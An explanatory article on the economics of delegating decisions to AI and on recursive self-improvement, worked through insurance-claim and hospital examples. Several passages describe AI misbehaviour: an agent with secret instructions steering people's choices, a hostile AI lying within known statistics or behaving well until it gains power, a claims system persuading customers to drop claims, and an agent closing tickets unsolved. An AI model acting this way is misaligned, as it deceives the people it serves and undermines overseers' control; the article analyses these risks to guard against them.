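# Delegating Decisions to AI: Which Jobs It Can Do and How It Speeds Up Its Own Development

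## What are decision delegation and recursive self-improvement?

Decision delegation means giving an AI system the power to make a decision, with or without later review by a person. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then help produce the next ones. Economists have studied who decides what inside firms since at least the 1950s, while the idea of recursive self-improvement began in the 1960s as speculation about machines that design machines. The two overlap at AI companies, where staff now hand much of the work of building new models to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

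### Tasks, decisions and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reading a repair invoice. A decision is a choice between actions that have different consequences. A job is a set of tasks and decisions assigned to one person. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, reads the file, checks the policy, rings the claimant, estimates the damage, decides whether to pay and writes the letter. The tasks also involve smaller decisions, such as whether an invoice looks odd enough to justify calling the builder.

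Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as breaking work into pieces. A handler who uses software to add up the invoices has handed over only a task. Letting software decide whether the family gets its money hands over a decision, and somebody then has to work out who is responsible for a mistake.

A decision itself has parts. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard economic account, in which a decision maker picks an action x whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on an uncertain state of the world θ. Prediction turns the available data into probabilities for each state. Judgment works out u, that is, how much each action would be worth in each state. The action is then whichever x has the highest expected payoff:

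maximise over x: Σ P(θ | data) × u(x, θ)

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment, but the same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose a customer claims $2,000 for a flooded floor and an AI system puts the chance of fraud at 30 per cent (the figures here are invented). Paying a fraudulent claim costs the insurer $2,000. Refusing an honest one also does harm, because the customer may appeal or leave, and a family has to live with a ruined floor. If the insurer values that harm at $500, paying has an expected cost of 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 and refusing has one of 0.7 × $500 = $350, so it should refuse. If it values the harm at $6,000, the same prediction gives refusing an expected cost of 0.7 × $6,000 = $4,200, so it should pay. The insurer should refuse only if the chance of fraud is above 20 per cent at the lower valuation, or above 75 per cent at the higher one.

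Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can supply the judgment. That was reasonable when AI mostly meant software that classified images and transactions. The assumption is less safe now that a language model will put a figure on a wrongful refusal when asked, although that figure may not match what the insurer or the claimant cares about. Separating judgment from the rest of the decision still helps show what an organisation has delegated. An insurer that sets the $6,000 itself and lets software do the rest has kept the judgment while delegating thousands of individual decisions.

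One person can also make the prediction and another the judgment. A radiologist may report a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant, and someone must then weigh the risk of a needless biopsy against the risk of a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist or a doctor later in the patient's care should do this.

### Five degrees of delegation

An insurer that wants help from AI has more than two options. The table gives five, in order of how much it hands over.

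| Arrangement | What happens to the claim | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system estimates the chance of fraud and points out oddities in the file | Makes the whole choice |
| AI proposes, a person approves | The system recommends paying $1,850, and no money moves until the handler agrees | Settles each claim before anything happens |
| AI acts, a person can veto | The system schedules the payment for two days' time | Stops a payment within those two days |
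| AI acts, an auditor checks samples | The system pays or refuses at once, and an auditor later rereads one file in fifty | Finds patterns of error afterwards |
| AI acts unreviewed | The system pays or refuses, and nobody looks | Sets the rules beforehand |

In practice, organisations mix these forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case human control as the strongest and slowest form, which turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows. It recommends matching the form to the stakes. An insurer might let the system pay small claims subject to audit, but require a handler's approval for large sums or vulnerable customers.

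The value of a veto or an audit depends on what the insurer can undo. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a basic property of any delegated task, and want tighter control over steps such as making a financial trade or deleting a database than over drafting an email. A veto helps only if the handler reviews the decision before the insurer pays. An audit comes too late to prevent an error in the file under review, but the insurer can use it to correct the rule applied to later files.

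A position in the table describes what the rules permit, but an AI system may make more or fewer decisions in practice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, separates an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). A system allowed to settle every claim under $5,000 may still refer half of them to a handler. The opposite case, where the rules require a human decision but no human really makes one, is more worrying, and economists had a theory of it long before AI agents existed.

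### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is any good. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she approves what the subordinate proposes, which is her best choice given what she knows rather than a sign of laziness, because the subordinate's interests overlap at least partly with hers and a project she picked blind could be far worse.

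If the boss informs herself about a fraction E of the choices, and the subordinate about a fraction e, the subordinate holds real authority over (1 − E) × e of them. For example, if a claims handler has time to study one file in twenty and an AI system makes a recommendation on every file, she controls 5 per cent of the claims and the system controls 95 per cent, though her name is on all of them. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people with careers and perks to protect, which an AI system does not have, but this part of their argument applies whenever the proposals sometimes differ from what an informed boss would choose. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a system that produces recommendations faster than anyone can read them creates both. Who ought to hold authority is a separate question, with its own models.

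Reading everything may not be enough either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and finds that a system can also gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the system's summary of a claim leaves out the neighbour's statement, a handler who reads the whole summary still decides without that evidence. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Some of those people would have chosen the same option anyway, so the figure alone does not measure the agent's influence, but it is high enough to suggest that a signature is weak evidence of a human decision.

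If a handler would approve any proposal, the system's output alone determines the result, and her authority is only formal. A perfect approval rate doesn't prove that she would approve anything, because a careful handler might agree every time with a very good system. The difference would show only when the system made a bad proposal, so Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed ones and counting how many the approver overrides. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial, and its holder may take the blame for outcomes she could not control.

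### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) considered the most consequential task that people could hand over to machines, which is designing the machines themselves. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

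Good was too confident in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that it need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something the machines cannot supply. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, as Good said it would, but each improvement is half the size of the one before: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The series could continue forever without producing a machine 22 per cent better than the first.

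Good also started with a machine that is better than people at everything. The systems that now help with AI research do not meet that description, but the vocabulary has broadened to include them.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, as an extension of Good's argument. People who use the term agree that it involves feedback from AI capabilities to further improvements in AI, but they disagree about how much feedback is required. A note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes three camps. The first, which includes Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, counts any feedback. The second, which includes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning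 that the growth rate keeps rising. The third and strictest camp requires AI to do the whole job of improving AI without people.

Whether recursive self-improvement has started can depend on how it is defined. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and stated, "We are not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems. These statements are compatible, because AI can contribute a lot to a company's AI research without being able to develop its own successor fully autonomously.

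*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a different test, based on effort. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and these gains must continue from each system to the next. By this standard, progress might speed up for years without any recursive self-improvement, because more people and computers were being used even as each advance took more effort.

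It is least confusing to use "recursive self-improvement" for the feedback loop itself and separate names for the stronger claims. Cunningham and colleagues supply most of these names. AI research is automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. It is automated once companies run it that way, which regulation or slow adoption could delay. Evidence that AI research is automatable is therefore weak evidence that it has been automated. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that the available data consist mainly of tests of what AI can do, which may not reflect how far real research has changed.

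Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute (the computing power used to train models). Full automation does not guarantee it, for the same reason that Good's explosion is not guaranteed. Whether it happens depends on how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others. A period of faster progress does not demonstrate it either if the companies were also hiring and buying more chips.

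An intelligence explosion, in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If capabilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, the doubling times add up to 24 months, so capabilities would become infinite at the end of the second year. If the doubling times are instead 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), progress still keeps accelerating, but the total time grows without limit, so capabilities never become infinite. No physical process reaches infinity, so many writers use the phrase more loosely, to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

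### AI research as a job

AI research divides into tasks and decisions, just as claims handling does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has broken it down into more than sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on O*NET, the occupational database that economists use for other work. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The decisions have the same parts as in other jobs. Someone choosing an experiment must predict whether an idea will work, judge what the answer is worth against other uses of the same chips, and commit the chips. OpenAI's milestones also separate tasks from decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that the company believes it has reached an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims by March 2028 for an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. The limits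 on delegation in an insurance office, including the effort of checking AI's work and the decisions that people keep, should therefore also apply in an AI laboratory. But a laboratory builds the next system to which it will delegate, so these limits may change from one year to the next. At least one already applies, as Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than its engineers can read it.

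## When does it pay to give a decision to an AI system?

Handing over a decision means giving up control, so it is worthwhile only if the decision improves by more than the lost control is worth. It may improve because the new decision maker already knows more. Having the final say may also motivate a person to find out more, and much of the economic theory is about this effect. The effect matters for AI because, although a program doesn't try harder when someone trusts it, the effort of the people working alongside it depends on who has the final say.

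### Authority and effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate both search for good projects, and two fractions measure how far their interests overlap. The boss gets a fraction α of what her own favourite project would give her if the subordinate's favourite is chosen, and he gets a fraction β of what his own would give him if hers is chosen. If α and β are both 1, the boss and the subordinate agree completely.

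The subordinate searches harder when he stands to gain more. Suppose his favourite project is worth b to him, and the boss informs herself with probability E. If she has formal authority, his findings matter only when she knows nothing, so finding his favourite is worth (1 − E) × b to him. If he has authority, he gets his favourite whenever he finds it. If he doesn't find it, he relies on the boss's suggestion, which arrives with probability E and is worth βb to him, so finding his favourite is worth an extra (1 − βE) × b. With E = 0.4 and β = 0.5, receiving authority raises his gain from 60 per cent of b to 80 per cent.

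The subordinate makes the extra effort only if the boss really gives up the power to overrule him. But he will then choose his own favourite even when she knows of something she likes better. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect bosses to keep the decisions they already understand well, where a subordinate's research adds little, and to delegate those that matter a lot to him and little to her. They also describe a middle course: the subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can reverse his decision only with great difficulty, so she steps in only when the loss is large.

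Most of this does not apply if the subordinate is an AI system. An insurer can set how long its software searches, whether or not the software makes the final decision. The argument about motivation then applies to the claims handler who works alongside the software.

### When a better AI gives a worse result

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model by replacing the boss's own research with an AI. For example, an insurer gives either a handler or an AI the final say on a claim. The handler then chooses how much effort to put into investigating. The one without the final say reports any findings, and the other decides.

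The AI finds the insurer's best option, worth B, with probability E. It does so at no extra cost and always recommends that option. The handler finds out with probability e, but she has her own preferences (she may want to avoid an awkward phone call), and her favourite is worth only αB to the insurer. If neither finds out anything, the insurer gets nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore:

AI decides: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

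Handler decides: e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

If the handler worked equally hard whoever had the final say, the AI should always have it. The final say matters only when both have found something, and the AI then picks what the insurer wants. But when the AI has the final say, the handler's work counts only if the AI finds nothing, so she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Her incentives are those of the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, with the AI as the boss.

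The table shows an example with invented figures. The best option is worth $100 to the insurer, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The handler's cost of effort rises with the square of her effort, and without an AI she would establish the facts of every claim.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Handler's effort if the AI decides | Insurer's payoff if the AI decides | Handler's effort if she decides | Insurer's payoff if she decides |
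|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | $80.00 | 100% | $80.00 |
| 40% | 60% | $68.80 | 80% | $72.00 |
| 60% | 40% | $72.80 | 70% | $74.00 |
| 80% | 20% | $83.20 | 60% | $80.00 |
| Always | 0% | $100.00 | 50% | $90.00 |

An AI that works 40 per cent of the time leaves the insurer worse off than no AI, whoever decides, because the insurer loses more from the handler's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The handler should keep the decision until the AI works about two-thirds of the time, and above that the AI should decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best one available. This can happen even if the handler wants exactly what the insurer wants (α = 1). In that case, the insurer gets $100 with no AI. If the AI decides, the insurer gets $75 when the AI works half the time and $100 when it is perfect.

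However, the example generously assumes that the handler investigates every claim when she works without an AI. If she would investigate only half of them, the insurer gets $40 without the AI. Adding the 40 per cent AI raises this to $54.40 if the AI decides, or $56 if the handler does. The surprising result therefore requires a person who works hard alone but quickly cuts back when helped. Some staff are like that, but an insurer can't learn from a theoretical model whether its own are.

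A biased AI can also be useful in this model. Suppose the handler makes the decision, and half of the 40 per cent AI's recommendations are now worth only $60 to the insurer and almost nothing to the handler. She doesn't want to rely on them, so she raises her effort from 80 to 88 per cent, and the insurer's payoff rises from $72 to about $74. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI", and it works only if the bias hurts the handler sufficiently more than it hurts the insurer. It is hard to recommend, because in this example the insurer would do better still by switching the AI off, and the model assumes that the handler never quits.

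*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists have mostly treated AI as a tool that firms add to production, and the AI in this model is close to that. It either has the answer or doesn't, whereas a present-day agent can request photographs, read the builder's website and write to the claimant. Where the agent can collect everything the handler could, her effort no longer matters much, and there is little reason to motivate her by leaving her the decision. The argument still holds where only a person can get the facts, as in Athey and colleagues' example of a hiring manager who notices things about an applicant that are not on the CV.

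An agent's search also costs money, because it uses tokens, the chunks of text that models process. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a customer who pays the supplier a share of an answer's value and sees the answer's quality, but not which model produced it or how many tokens it used. Suppose the supplier would not run the model for a share below 4 per cent. By the paper's formula, the customer's best offer is the square root of 4 per cent, which is 20 per cent, and the supplier then stops at 80 per cent of the quality that the model could reach. A customer who ran the same model directly would continue to 96 per cent. The supplier may also switch to a cheaper model if the share is too low. The problem of hidden effort can therefore move from the handler to the company that supplies the AI.

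High reliability doesn't always require a change in the rules. Gans's *AI as Strategist* compares leading by formal control with leading by influence and finds that an AI needs less formal authority in the areas where it performs best.

### Why cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable

Athey and colleagues assume that the AI knows what the insurer wants. Agrawal and colleagues, in their theory of prediction and judgment, assume instead that even the insurer has to work this out case by case.

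Their model has a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse. For example, an insurer dealing with a leaking pipe (again with invented figures) can pay cash, which is worth $60 whatever the damage, or send its own repair team, which is worth either $100 or nothing. The leak is equally likely to have reached the structure of the house or not, and in either situation there is an even chance that the repair team is the right choice. The insurer learns which situation the house is in through prediction, and what a repair would be worth in that situation through judgment.

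| What the insurer has | What it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pays cash | $60 |
| Prediction only | Pays cash | $60 |
| Judgment only | Sends the team if that is right in both situations (one time in four), and otherwise pays cash | $70 |
| Both | Sends the team if that is right in the actual situation (one time in two), and otherwise pays cash | $80 |

Prediction alone is worthless here, because knowing that the leak has reached the structure doesn't help if nobody has worked out what a repair would then be worth. Judgment adds $10 without prediction and $20 with it, so a fall in the price of prediction makes judgment more valuable. The insurer also sends the repair team twice as often as it would with judgment alone. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) stress this effect in *Exploring the impact of artificial intelligence*: better prediction lets people take riskier decisions,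 which could make outcomes more variable.

In the full model, judgment takes time. Prediction saves some of that time because the insurer only has to think about the situation that has actually arisen. As an exception to the general result, once judgment is very easy, further improvements in it make prediction less valuable. If the delay from thinking a situation through reduces the payoff by a tenth, prediction adds about $11 to the value of the decision, but if thinking is free and instant, prediction adds only $10 because the insurer can work through both situations beforehand.

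In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate two skills. Payoff judgment means knowing what to do once the situation is clear, and opportunity judgment means noticing that something could be improved. They model a worker who keeps improving a product until she fails to spot another opportunity. If she spots one with probability γ each time, and each improvement is worth M, the process is worth γM / (1 − γ). Suppose a new tool doubles M from $10 to $20. A worker with γ = 0.5 gains $10 from the tool, whereas one with γ = 0.8 gains $40. In their model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable. They usually make payoff judgment more valuable too, but not if people cut back their own effort too far, the danger that Athey and colleagues had identified.

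### Writing the judgment down in advance

An insurer can automate a whole decision if it can say in advance what to do in every situation the AI can recognise. Agrawal and colleagues use this to explain why cars can drive themselves. They argue that once software can predict what is around the car, it is fairly easy to describe what the car should do.

They suggest that automation may come first at both extremes of complexity. Burst pipes happen every week, so the insurer knows how to handle them and can write a rule. Other claims are so strange that no system can tell one kind from another. Nobody can do better than give those a standard response, which software can do. People are most useful in between, where the AI can identify the situation but it comes up too rarely for anyone to have written a rule, such as a burst aquarium. So the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately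 complex ones.

Better prediction enlarges this middle group at first, because the AI can tell apart situations that used to look alike. The insurer may later study how its handlers dealt with aquariums and turn that into a rule, which would shrink the group again. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The three economists' 2025 paper tentatively suggests that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because it requires someone to fix the judgment in advance at the point when good judgment has become most valuable.

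Language models weaken this argument. A manager can write "be generous to first-time claimants", and a model will apply the instruction to a claim she never considered, such as one for a burst aquarium. The model predicts what she would have wanted, so nobody codes the judgment for that case beforehand or exercises it when the claim arrives. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb accepted that enough data can turn judgment into a prediction problem, and said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. But he also said that there may never be enough data on some judgments, that people's tastes change, and that much of what people mean by a goal stays implicit.

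Delegation can go wrong in what the instructions leave implicit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes them without solving the customers' problems. A good employee might ask whether the manager really meant that, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request. Plain language makes a goal much easier to state, but the statement is still incomplete, and the system fills in the rest from its training. Goldfarb concludes that a firm choosing an AI vendor is also delegating its sense of what matters, so it should work out what matters before it talks to any vendors.

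Delegating a decision also raises the question of whose goals the system should pursue. In *Book review*, a discussion of a textbook by Gans, Kasy (2026) objects that economists treat judgment as working out payoffs, when it often involves a conflict of interest. He also notes that machine-learning researchers build algorithms as automated decision makers, typically with no human in the loop, so somebody has to choose an objective at the start. An insurer and a family with a ruined floor may both understand how much a wrongful refusal harms the family but disagree about how much that harm should count, and better prediction will not settle their disagreement.

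### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that is either completely aligned with its user or tries to do as much harm as possible, and the user can't tell which. Their example is a hospital deciding which patients should have an operation for an irregular heartbeat. Operating on a patient who needs it is worth 1, operating on one who doesn't is worth −1, and not operating is worth 0.

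Suppose the hospital knows from past data that 25 per cent of patients need the operation. Without further information, it operates on nobody. The hospital can let the AI see another patient attribute, such as how symptoms vary over time, without knowing whether the attribute is useful. The AI then reports what share of patients with and without the attribute need surgery, and the hospital operates on any group where the reported share is at least half. The AI has real authority even though it only advises, because the hospital follows its report mechanically.

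A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the 25 per cent figure that the hospital already knows. If the attribute picks out 1 per cent of patients, the best case is that all of them need surgery and an honest AI reports it, for a gain of 0.01 per patient in the population. The worst case is that none of them need it and a hostile AI claims that they all do, for a loss of 0.01. The AI can't get the other 99 per cent into surgery, because a claim that half of them need it would contradict the past data. The hospital can therefore limit the damage by restricting how many patients the attribute picks out.

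If the attribute singles out a share q of patients, and the hospital puts weight w on the worst case, its payoff is:

q × (1 − w) − q × w = q × (1 − 2w)

One can read w as the probability that the AI is hostile. If w is below one half, a larger q is always better, up to the 25 per cent of patients who need surgery. If w is above one half, the hospital should show the AI nothing. An intermediate q is never better, because each additional patient adds as much to the possible loss as to the possible gain.

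The threshold of one half applies only if a needless operation does as much harm as a necessary one does good. If the harm were nine times the good, the hospital should use the AI only if w were below 10 per cent. The best and worst cases are also extreme, since in them the attribute is as helpful, or as open to abuse, as it could be.

The rule changes if between a third and two-thirds of patients need surgery, because a hostile AI then has more believable lies to choose from. Suppose 40 per cent need it and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The AI can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need surgery and nobody in the smaller group does. This fits the known total, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. The hospital then operates on the larger group, though possibly none of them need it, so it risks losing 0.6 to gain 0.4. If the hospital instead chooses an attribute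 that singles out slightly under 20 per cent of patients, both the gain and the loss are limited to about 0.2. The hospital should give the AI full information if w is below one third, only this more limited attribute if w is between one third and one half, and no information if w is higher.

Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose how informative the attribute can be. If no more than a third of patients need surgery, a moderately worried hospital should choose attributes that can prove a patient needs the operation but can never prove that a patient doesn't. That way, even a hostile AI sends some patients to surgery who need it. With 20 per cent of patients in need and w at 50 per cent, such a hospital would single out about 11 per cent of its patients. It would keep using the AI until w reached 62.5 per cent.

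In this model the hospital's main safeguard is its control over what the AI sees. That suits a system that receives a spreadsheet and returns a report, but an agent with a web browser can look up attributes that nobody gave it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how such an agent acts on sources that its principal never sees and might have rejected. The insurer or hospital should still limit the number of people affected, but it has to do so through permissions, for example by letting a new claims system refuse at most 1 per cent of claims. Looking inside the system may not reveal its type either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents plausibly hold information about a task in internal representations that their principals can't read reliably.

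### Partial alignment

Claims software is more likely to have roughly the right goals, with some errors, than the goal of doing as much harm as possible. Fudenberg and Liang leave this case for future work, and Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) address it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They point out that people routinely delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees, because the adviser's competence is worth more than the fees.

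Their main result is that being willing to hand over any decision requires near-perfect alignment, while handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Near-perfect alignment here means that once the user knows the agent's beliefs and preferences, she agrees with how it would rank every pair of options. In their example of handing over one kind of decision, someone thinks there is an even chance of rain and has to accept or decline a bet on it. Her adviser puts the chance at 60 per cent on days when it rains and 40 per cent on days when it doesn't. She should let the adviser decide on any such bet, even though the adviser is far too cautious and turns down some bets that are certain to win. She would do better by hearing the forecast and betting herself, but that takes time, which is often what she wanted to save by delegating.

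Herrmann and colleagues add a consideration they call reach, which is missing from the classic models. A capable agent has options that a person lacks, and it may get into situations that a person would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. For example, a claims system that can write to customers could talk them into withdrawing their claims. An insurer that tested the system only on the handler's old files would learn how well it settles those claims, but not how persuasive it is. This seems to me the most serious gap between the classic theory and today's agents, because the classic models fix the set of options before anyone decides who should choose among them.

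The older models also assign authority only once, at the start. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continually as evidence comes in. That suits an AI that makes honest mistakes, since each batch of claims reveals something about its error rate. A hostile AI could behave well until it had more power. For that case, Fudenberg and Liang cite a proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix tests with real tasks so that the system can't tell them apart. With either method, somebody has to check whether the AI was right, which can take as much work as making the decision.

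## How does the cost of checking limit delegation?

An AI system that is usually right can still be a poor choice for a task if its mistakes do serious harm and are hard to find. An organisation can reasonably delegate to a system that makes more mistakes than a person if those mistakes do little harm or someone can easily catch them.

### Three ways to settle a claim

Suppose an insurer can settle its claims in three ways (all the figures are invented). A handler costs $10 per claim and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. An AI system costs $0.50 and gets 4 per cent wrong. The insurer can also pay a reviewer $4 to check each of the AI's decisions. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and the handler redoes those claims at the usual $10. If a mistake that nobody catches costs L, the expected cost per claim is:

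Handler: 10 + 0.02 × L

AI, unreviewed: 0.50 + 0.04 × L

AI, checked: 0.50 + 4 + (0.04 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.04 × 0.2 × L)

| Cost of a mistake | Cost of a check | Handler | AI, unreviewed | AI, checked | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4 | $11.00 | $2.50 | $5.22 | AI, unreviewed |
| $2,000 | $4 | $50.00 | $80.50 | $20.82 | AI, checked |
| $2,000 | $40 | $50.00 | $80.50 | $56.82 | Handler |

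The AI is equally accurate in every row, but the best arrangement is different in each. When a check costs $4, reviewing the AI's work saves money only if a mistake costs more than $135. If a mistake costs $2,000, the insurer should keep the claims with the handler when a check costs more than about $33.

The formula assumes that the handler makes no mistakes when she redoes a claim. If she still gets 2 per cent wrong, checked AI costs at most $1.28 more, which doesn't change how the options rank. Checking only the AI's work also makes little difference to the comparison. An equally good $4 check on the handler's own decisions would reduce her cost at $2,000 per mistake to $22.16, still slightly more than checked AI.

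Checking $10 worth of work can cost $40 because the handler can't always just redo the claim and compare answers. That works when there is one right answer, such as the sum of the invoices. But two good repair plans may have little in common, so a reviewer has to find out whether the proposed plan will keep the water out.

The 80 per cent catch rate could also easily fall. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. If each mistake costs $2,000 and each check costs $4, the reviewer has to catch at least 43 per cent of the mistakes for the AI with checking to be a better choice than the handler. A tired reviewer who catches 40 per cent still improves the AI's work a lot, but the insurer would do better to let the handler settle the claims.

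### Verifiability and reversibility

Besides reversibility, Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability, or how easily and cheaply an outcome can be checked, as a basic property of a task. A mathematical proof is easy to check, so people can accept one from a system they don't trust. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it needs either a trusted researcher or a lot of expensive oversight.

Whether a decision can be reversed affects when it has to be checked. Suppose the insurer pays claims at once and checks them a week later, when correcting a mistake costs an extra $100. At $2,000 per uncaught mistake, the expected cost rises only from $20.82 to $24.02, and honest customers get their money sooner. If the insurer can't undo anything after a week, the late check is wasted and the expected cost is $84.50. Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake, so a task that is reversible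 but hard to verify may be riskier than it looks.

Tomašev and colleagues propose breaking a task down until someone can check each piece, for example with a test or a formal proof. This can make a large task much safer to delegate, but the whole can still fail even if every piece passes. In an insurance claim, the invoice may be genuine, the policy valid and the builder registered, but the customer may have already claimed for the same flood from another insurer. Also, for a small enough task, arranging the check takes more effort than the task is worth.

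### Why a small change can cause a jump

Suppose again that a check costs $40 and a mistake $2,000, but the AI now gets 2.5 per cent of claims wrong. Unreviewed AI then costs $50.50 per claim, so the handler is still slightly cheaper at $50. If the AI's error rate falls to 2.4 per cent, unreviewed AI costs $48.50 and checked AI $50.29. This slight improvement leads the insurer to switch from having a person settle every claim to having nobody review any of them, and more customers suffer a mistake than when the handler did the work.

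Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study such jumps when the worker, rather than the employer, decides how to use the AI. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking its output. By hand, the worker succeeds with probability p_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. Effort s detects an AI error with probability φ(s), which is zero without any effort and rises more and more slowly as effort increases. The worker redoes a task after detecting an error, and may fail again:

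chance of success = (1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

Workers differ in how many AI errors they detect for a given effort (α) and how easily they can do the task by hand (β). They weigh the benefit of success and the loss from failure against the effort their work takes. The employer has more at stake in success than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

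Everything in the worker's calculation is proportional to d, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is even slightly worthwhile, so is delegating all of them, and d jumps from 0 to 1. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything with checks, or delegates everything without checks.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the AI costs nothing to run. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. A worker who is bad at checking loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units by delegating a task, but saves the cost of doing it. If the task costs the worker 1.39 units, the worker does it by hand. If it costs 1.41, the worker delegates it unchecked, and the task's value to the employer falls from about 7.1 to 4.9. A slight increase in the worker's cost can therefore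 leave the employer much worse off, even though the worker reasons correctly in both cases.

A better AI can make this worse. Suppose the task costs the worker 1 unit and the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent. Delegating now loses only 0.7 units, so a worker who is bad at checking hands over the task, and the employer's value drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Athey and colleagues reached a similar result through a different mechanism, in which a better AI led the handler to investigate less. Learning to check can also do harm. A worker with the same costs who becomes just good enough at checking to start using the 65 per cent AI will catch about 35 per cent of its errors and succeed slightly less often than by hand.

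The jumps are sharp because Huang and colleagues assume that the hundredth delegated task is as attractive as the first. When they instead make each additional task less attractive to delegate, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is smoother. A whole company would probably change more smoothly too, because its workers would switch at different times. But the mismatch between what suits the worker and what suits the employer remains. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for visible checking leads more of them to check, although the employer has to be able to tell real checking from merely ticking a box.

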